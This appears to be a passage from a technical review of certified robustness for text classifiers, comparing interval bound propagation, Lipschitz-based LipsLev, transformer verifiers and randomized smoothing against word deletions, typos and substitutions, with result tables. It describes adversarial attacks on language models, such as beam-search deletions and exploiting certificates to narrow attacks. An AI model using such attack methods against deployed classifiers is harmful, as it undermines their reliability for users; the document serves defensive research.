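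Feng and colleagues proposed the last alternative, entropy regularisation, which trains a model to spread its probability more evenly across the labels. When they applied it to reduced inputs, the shortest hypotheses that preserved a prediction grew from 1.5 to 2.2 words on average, with no loss of accuracy. Applying it to randomly shortened inputs brought no such improvement.

The experiments used two NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. MNLI's premises are 6.2 tokens longer on average. The table gives percentages of test items. "Survives search" means adversarial accuracy against a beam search of width ten.

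| Training | SNLI: nominal | SNLI: verified | SNLI: survives search | MNLI: nominal | MNLI: verified | MNLI: survives search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 60.00 | 7.77 | 8.77 |
| Data augmentation | 76.37 | 5.09 | 6.27 | 62.02 | 1.93 | 4.26 |
| Adversarial, random | 76.89 | 1.79 | 4.16 | 61.89 | 2.60 | 5.04 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 76.09 | 5.48 | 23.76 | 58.74 | 0.45 | 7.44 |
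| Entropy regularisation | 77.32 | 5.82 | 6.28 | 60.74 | 8.83 | 9.47 |
| IBP | 75.51 | 18.36 | 19.26 | 44.95 | 17.44 | 19.07 |

On SNLI, IBP training raised verified accuracy more than sixfold and lowered nominal accuracy by 1.7 points. About three quarters of the model's correct predictions still had no certificate. Beam search found actual violations for nearly all of those inputs, so loose bounds explain little of the shortfall.

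### A model that never reads the premise

The MNLI result is much less attractive. Nominal accuracy fell by 15 points to 44.95%, while guessing among three labels gives about 33%. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of MNLI hypotheses, and it reached 54.3%. This classifier never sees the premise, so it is as under-sensitive to the premise as a model can be. Yet all of its correct predictions meet the specification, because deleting premise words cannot change its confidence. That is three times the share that IBP training achieved. The classifier is also more accurate on ordinary inputs than the IBP-trained model.

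A high score on this specification is therefore no evidence that a model uses the premise. Only the ordinary classification loss discourages a model from ignoring the premise, and on MNLI a model can reduce that loss considerably by using shortcuts. Models newer than those of 2020 still have this problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from MNLI pairs and found that models answering without a reasoning step, including current large language models, kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, a dataset designed to contain fewer shortcuts, they kept 14–29%.

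The way the group selected its models may have made the trade-off look worse. They tuned every method, including standard training, for verified accuracy and stopped each run when verified accuracy was highest. That probably helps explain why their standard model scored 77.22% on SNLI when Parikh and colleagues had reported 86.3%. Kaulen and colleagues argue, from experiments on images, that a single tuned configuration is a poor basis for comparing certified training methods. They recommend plotting the best achievable combinations of nominal and certified accuracy. A weaker hinge loss on MNLI might have kept more nominal accuracy and still produced a useful number of certificates, but the results in the table aren't enough to tell.

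### When the better model has fewer certificates

IBP verification is much faster than beam search or exhaustive search. On 300 SNLI items, one graphics processor took 2 seconds to compute ordinary predictions and 3 seconds for IBP verification. Beam search took 505 seconds. Exhaustive search took 45,674 seconds, or nearly 13 hours, even though it stopped at the first violation and tried at most 200,000 reductions per item, too few to cover every reduction of an 18-word premise.

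For inputs of up to 12 tokens there are at most 4,096 word subsets, few enough to try them all. Welbl and colleagues did this for the short inputs in the SNLI test set, which shows how many items truly meet the specification (again in percentages):

| Training | Survives search | Exhaustive | Verified by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.37 | 5.13 | 4.34 |
| Data augmentation | 8.78 | 8.59 | 6.48 |
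| Adversarial, random | 7.03 | 6.88 | 1.87 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 32.14 | 31.90 | 5.13 |
| Entropy regularisation | 9.28 | 8.90 | 8.35 |
| IBP | 20.94 | 20.68 | 19.29 |

IBP verification proves that the IBP-trained model meets the specification on 19.29% of items, compared with 5.13% for the model trained adversarially with beam search. But exhaustive search finds that the beam-trained model meets it on 31.90% of items and the IBP-trained model on 20.68%. IBP can therefore prove about 93% of the IBP-trained model's true successes, but only about 16% of the beam-trained model's.

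Verified accuracy depends on both the model and the verifier, so a low value may only mean that the interval bounds are loose. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern on images. Adversarial training barely tightened the interval bounds at any perturbation size, and a network generally doesn't need very tight bounds to be robust.

With typos, the adversarially trained model scored 49 points lower under exhaustive search than against HotFlip. With word deletions, the corresponding drop for the beam-trained model is only 0.24 points. Welbl and colleagues suggest that beam search covers the perturbation space better when inputs are short.

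For short inputs, the best choice is the beam-trained model with exhaustive search as the verifier. IBP matters for longer inputs, where exhaustive search is impractical. On the full SNLI test set, between 5.48% and 23.76% of items meet the specification under beam-search training and between 18.36% and 19.26% under IBP training, so either model could be better. On MNLI, the IBP-trained model is more compliant, with at least 17.44% of items meeting the specification compared with at most 7.44% for the beam-trained model, but its nominal accuracy is much lower.

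## Limits of interval bounds: insertions, deletions and deeper models

IBP could handle word and character substitutions because they don't change the length of the text and because the networks had only a few layers. Many ordinary typing errors do change the length, and modern language models are much deeper.

### Edits that change the length

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. IBP needs an input with a fixed number of coordinates, but an inserted character shifts every later character by one position. The simplex requires the effects of two edits to add up, and after such a shift they no longer do.

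Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the DeepMind method to insertions and deletions. They ran every altered text through the convolution and pooling layers, which turn texts of any length into vectors of the same size, and computed the intervals from those vectors. They couldn't extend this version of IBP beyond a single edit (distance 1). It also has to process many more texts, because an edit can insert any character at any point. A single text can have up to 33,742 altered versions on SST and 85,686 on AG News, more than 100 times as many as with DeepMind's neighbouring-key typos. That made IBP training impractical, so they used IBP to verify models trained for a different method.

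That method, LipsLev, relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change with its input. Let g(S) be the margin on text S, meaning the true label's logit minus a rival label's logit. If G is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, then for any other text S′

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × (Levenshtein distance between S and S′).

With a margin of 2.5 and G = 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.5, so no two edits can change the prediction to the rival label. Computing the margin takes one run of the network, however many altered texts there are.

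Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtain G by multiplying a constant for each layer. Inside the network, they measure distance by the cheapest way of turning one sequence of vectors into another. Replacing a vector costs the size of the difference, and inserting or deleting one costs the size of the vector itself. For a network with one convolutional layer,

G = ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ × (‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) × M(E).

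M(E) is the furthest that one edit can move the sequence of character embeddings. The middle factor is the sum of the sizes of the filter's q slices, because each character appears in q overlapping windows, at a different position in each. The first factor is the size of the difference between the two labels' weights in the last layer.

For a conventionally trained network, this product is far too large. One such model had 87.2% accuracy on held-out SST sentences, but its G was 129 and none of its predictions were certified. LipsLev training divides each layer's output by the layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1. With this training, accuracy fell to 66.6% and 7.2% of sentences were verified.

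The table compares the methods on models trained this way. It gives percentages of test texts, with the average time per text in brackets. The Fake-News results come from only 50 articles.

| Dataset | Nominal | Exhaustive, one edit | IBP, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 (29.1 s) | 29.10 (31.5 s) | 38.80 (0.01 s) | 13.93 |
| SST | 63.95 | 39.68 (2.3 s) | 33.94 (2.9 s) | 14.68 (0.001 s) | 0.99 |
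| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 (130 s) | 61.50 (138 s) | 31.37 (0.005 s) | 5.90 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 (979 s) | 91.33 (990 s) | 91.33 (0.01 s) | 75.33 |

LipsLev verifies more texts than IBP on AG News and fewer on SST and IMDB. The result depends partly on which norm the training uses to measure the size of a vector. With another norm, the two methods verify nearly the same share of SST texts, about 19%. For a single edit, there is no reason to use this version of IBP, because exhaustive search is slightly faster and gives the exact answer.

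LipsLev is useful when speed matters or when two edits are possible, since exhaustive search ran out of time at distance 2. At that distance, it verified 75.33% of Fake-News articles, and 79.33% survived an attack. On AG News, the figures were 13.93% and 46.47%, so the bound is loose there. The loss of accuracy is also severe, since the model in the table scores only about eight points higher on SST than the 55.7% a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

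### Why transformers are harder

Neither method covers transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. A transformer stacks many layers, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) lists IBP's result on BERT as "N.A." because the bounds were too loose to use.

Attention makes this worse by multiplying quantities that both depend on the input. Each word's vector produces a query and a key, and the product of one word's query with another's key determines how much the second word contributes to the first word's new vector. Suppose a query and a key both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and gives −1 to 1. These loose bounds then carry over into the bounds on the next layer's queries and keys.

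The decomposable attention model that Welbl and colleagues verified avoids much of this because its single attention step compares words that haven't yet influenced one another. After a transformer's first layer, each word's vector depends on the surrounding words, so one deletion can change every attention score in later layers.

Tokenisation is another obstacle. Transformers usually take subword tokens as input, which are frequent groups of characters, and a typo can split one token into three. A synonym may also have more tokens than the word it replaces. Substituting a single character or word can therefore change the length of the model's input. LipsLev would need a Lipschitz constant for the tokeniser, and standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

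Dedicated transformer verifiers replace intervals with linear bounds, which preserve some of the dependence on the input. For a query coordinate q between q_L and q_U and a key coordinate k between k_L and k_U, the product qk is never larger than either of these expressions:

k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L.

If the coordinates q and k both lie between 0 and 1, the upper bounds on their product simplify to q and k. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, the first bound is 0.9 and the second is 0.2. An established verifier by Shi and colleagues always uses the first. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two by taking the smaller. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so they can reuse existing linear bounds for ReLU.

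On 1,400 verification tasks, their method was more precise than Shi's in most cases but slower. The ten models were sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The certificates cover all movements of selected word vectors within a given distance, so they cover a synonym only if its vector lies within that distance. Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

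*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examines a single attention head, the unit that computes one set of attention weights. When the query can vary and each word vector can move anywhere within a box, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. When the allowed changes are a list of token substitutions, an efficient algorithm finds the head's exact worst case. On OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, Ataei's certificates were typically four to twenty times tighter than linear bounds.

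The result for listed substitutions fits the kind of specification DeepMind used, but it doesn't certify a whole model. In later layers, the input vectors to an attention head already mix information from several words. The possible vectors at one position then depend on every combination of substitutions at other positions, so they no longer form a short list.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids computing bounds inside the network. It builds a new classifier that makes many randomly altered copies of the input, labels each one with the original model, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this new classifier, and computing it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

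*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) creates the copies by deleting words at random. Suppose each word is deleted with probability ψ, and an attacker has replaced r words. With probability ψʳ, all r replaced words are deleted, leaving a shortened copy of the original text. The attacker can therefore change a label's share of the vote by at most 1 − ψʳ. At ψ = 0.9, six replacements can lower it by at most 47 percentage points, so if there are two labels, a winner with 98% of the vote keeps its majority. Similar bounds cover inserted and deleted words.

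The true vote share is unknown, so AdaptDel estimates it from 4,000 copies and uses a cautious lower limit. Each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence, whereas an IBP certificate is certain. The deletions happen before tokenisation, so subword tokens cause no difficulty.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length. The proof has to account for edits that change the length and therefore the rate. The group tested the method on RoBERTa, a transformer derived from BERT, with a minimum deletion rate of 90%. In the table, a misclassified text counts as zero certified edits.

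| Dataset | RoBERTa accuracy (%) | AdaptDel accuracy (%) | Mean certified word edits | Mean with a fixed 90% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five ratings | 69.25 | 56.98 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| IMDB | 93.48 | 87.99 | 2.86 | 2.35 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02 | 97.73 | 6.25 | 5.03 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.16 | 97.88 | 5.65 | 4.94 |

Smoothing works best when the evidence is spread throughout the text, as in spam, and reduces accuracy more when the distinctions are fine, as between Yelp ratings. On IMDB, raising the minimum rate from 50% to 95% increased the average number of certified edits from 0.34 to 4.26 but lowered accuracy from 94.64% to 85.25%.

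These few edits can involve any words, whereas Jia and colleagues allowed any number of edits but only from lists of similar words, so neither guarantee implies the other. Because any word is allowed, some certified edits should change the label, such as inserting "not" into a short review. Huang and colleagues, a different group from the DeepMind authors, acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

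AdaptDel's guarantee for deleted words concerns whether the label stays the same, while the specification of Welbl and colleagues concerns whether the model's confidence rises. Deletions that raise confidence from 80% to 95% therefore violate only the specification, and deletions that lower it from 60% to 40%, so that another label wins, violate only AdaptDel's guarantee. AdaptDel also trains RoBERTa to label texts with most of their words missing, which could make under-sensitivity worse.

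Because smoothing needs only a model's answers, it can also work through a commercial interface. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it to study word substitutions on ChatGPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. CluCERT then makes copies with random words replaced by synonyms, discards those outside the largest cluster of similar meanings, and takes a vote over the rest. The average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

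These numbers are better read as estimates than as guarantees. Wang and colleagues approximate a worst-case factor in the formula by assuming that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a copy contains a changed word. An attacker would choose words for which that assumption is false. The proof also assumes that two texts give identical copies once the changed words are masked, but the synonym that fills each gap depends on the word that was there. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text only, and an edit to the full text could alter which words are kept.

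### A certified accuracy that is an attack result

Some researchers still work on the smaller networks of 2019. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train convolutional and recurrent networks to limit both the slope and the curvature of their outputs. If word substitutions change the input coordinates by δ, output i changes by at most

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j,k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

where M bounds the first derivatives and T the second derivatives. Training penalises large entries in both.

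This inequality could produce certificates, but the headline figure of 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a topic classification dataset, is accuracy against one attack, not verified accuracy derived from the inequality. It was measured on 1,000 test items that the model had already classified correctly. Since the model's nominal accuracy is 63.3%, the result corresponds to an adversarial accuracy of about 57% on all test items.

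The comparison with earlier methods is also doubtful. S-GBT is the only method in the results whose accuracy under attack exceeds its nominal accuracy, which suggests that the baselines may count all test items. On IMDB, the paper reports 75.9% for IBP with a convolutional network, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured over all reviews. Converted to a share of all reviews, S-GBT's best result for the same type of network falls from 92.3% to about 73%. Bouri and colleagues leave word deletions to future work.

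### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness can create a false sense of security. An attacker only needs one kind of edit that the specification omits, and a developer who trusts the certificate may neglect other defences. A certificate shows that nearby inputs receive the same label, but this can be true of a successfully altered text as well as a clean one, so it doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with the input. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search, so developers should restrict access to the certificates.

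The best reply comes from an earlier paper, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), which points out that nobody can formally specify "every input with the same meaning". A second model could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once. A proof therefore has to cover a narrower, explicit set of changes, but within that set it ends the cycle of new attacks and defences.

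Mangal and colleagues also propose checking each input when it arrives and returning no answer if the check fails. This partly answers the objection about tampering. If an altered text passes, every text within the permitted edits has the same label, including the original, so the alteration did not change the label.

A certificate for an altered text covers the original only if the permitted edits are reversible. Under DeepMind's typo specification, a certificate for "sern" covers "seen" only if the specification allows "r" to be replaced with "e". When edit distance counts both insertions and deletions, any edit can be undone by one other edit. An AdaptDel certificate for an altered text therefore covers the original, provided that the attacker made no more edits than the certificate allows. If the model misclassified the original, the altered text receives the same wrong label.
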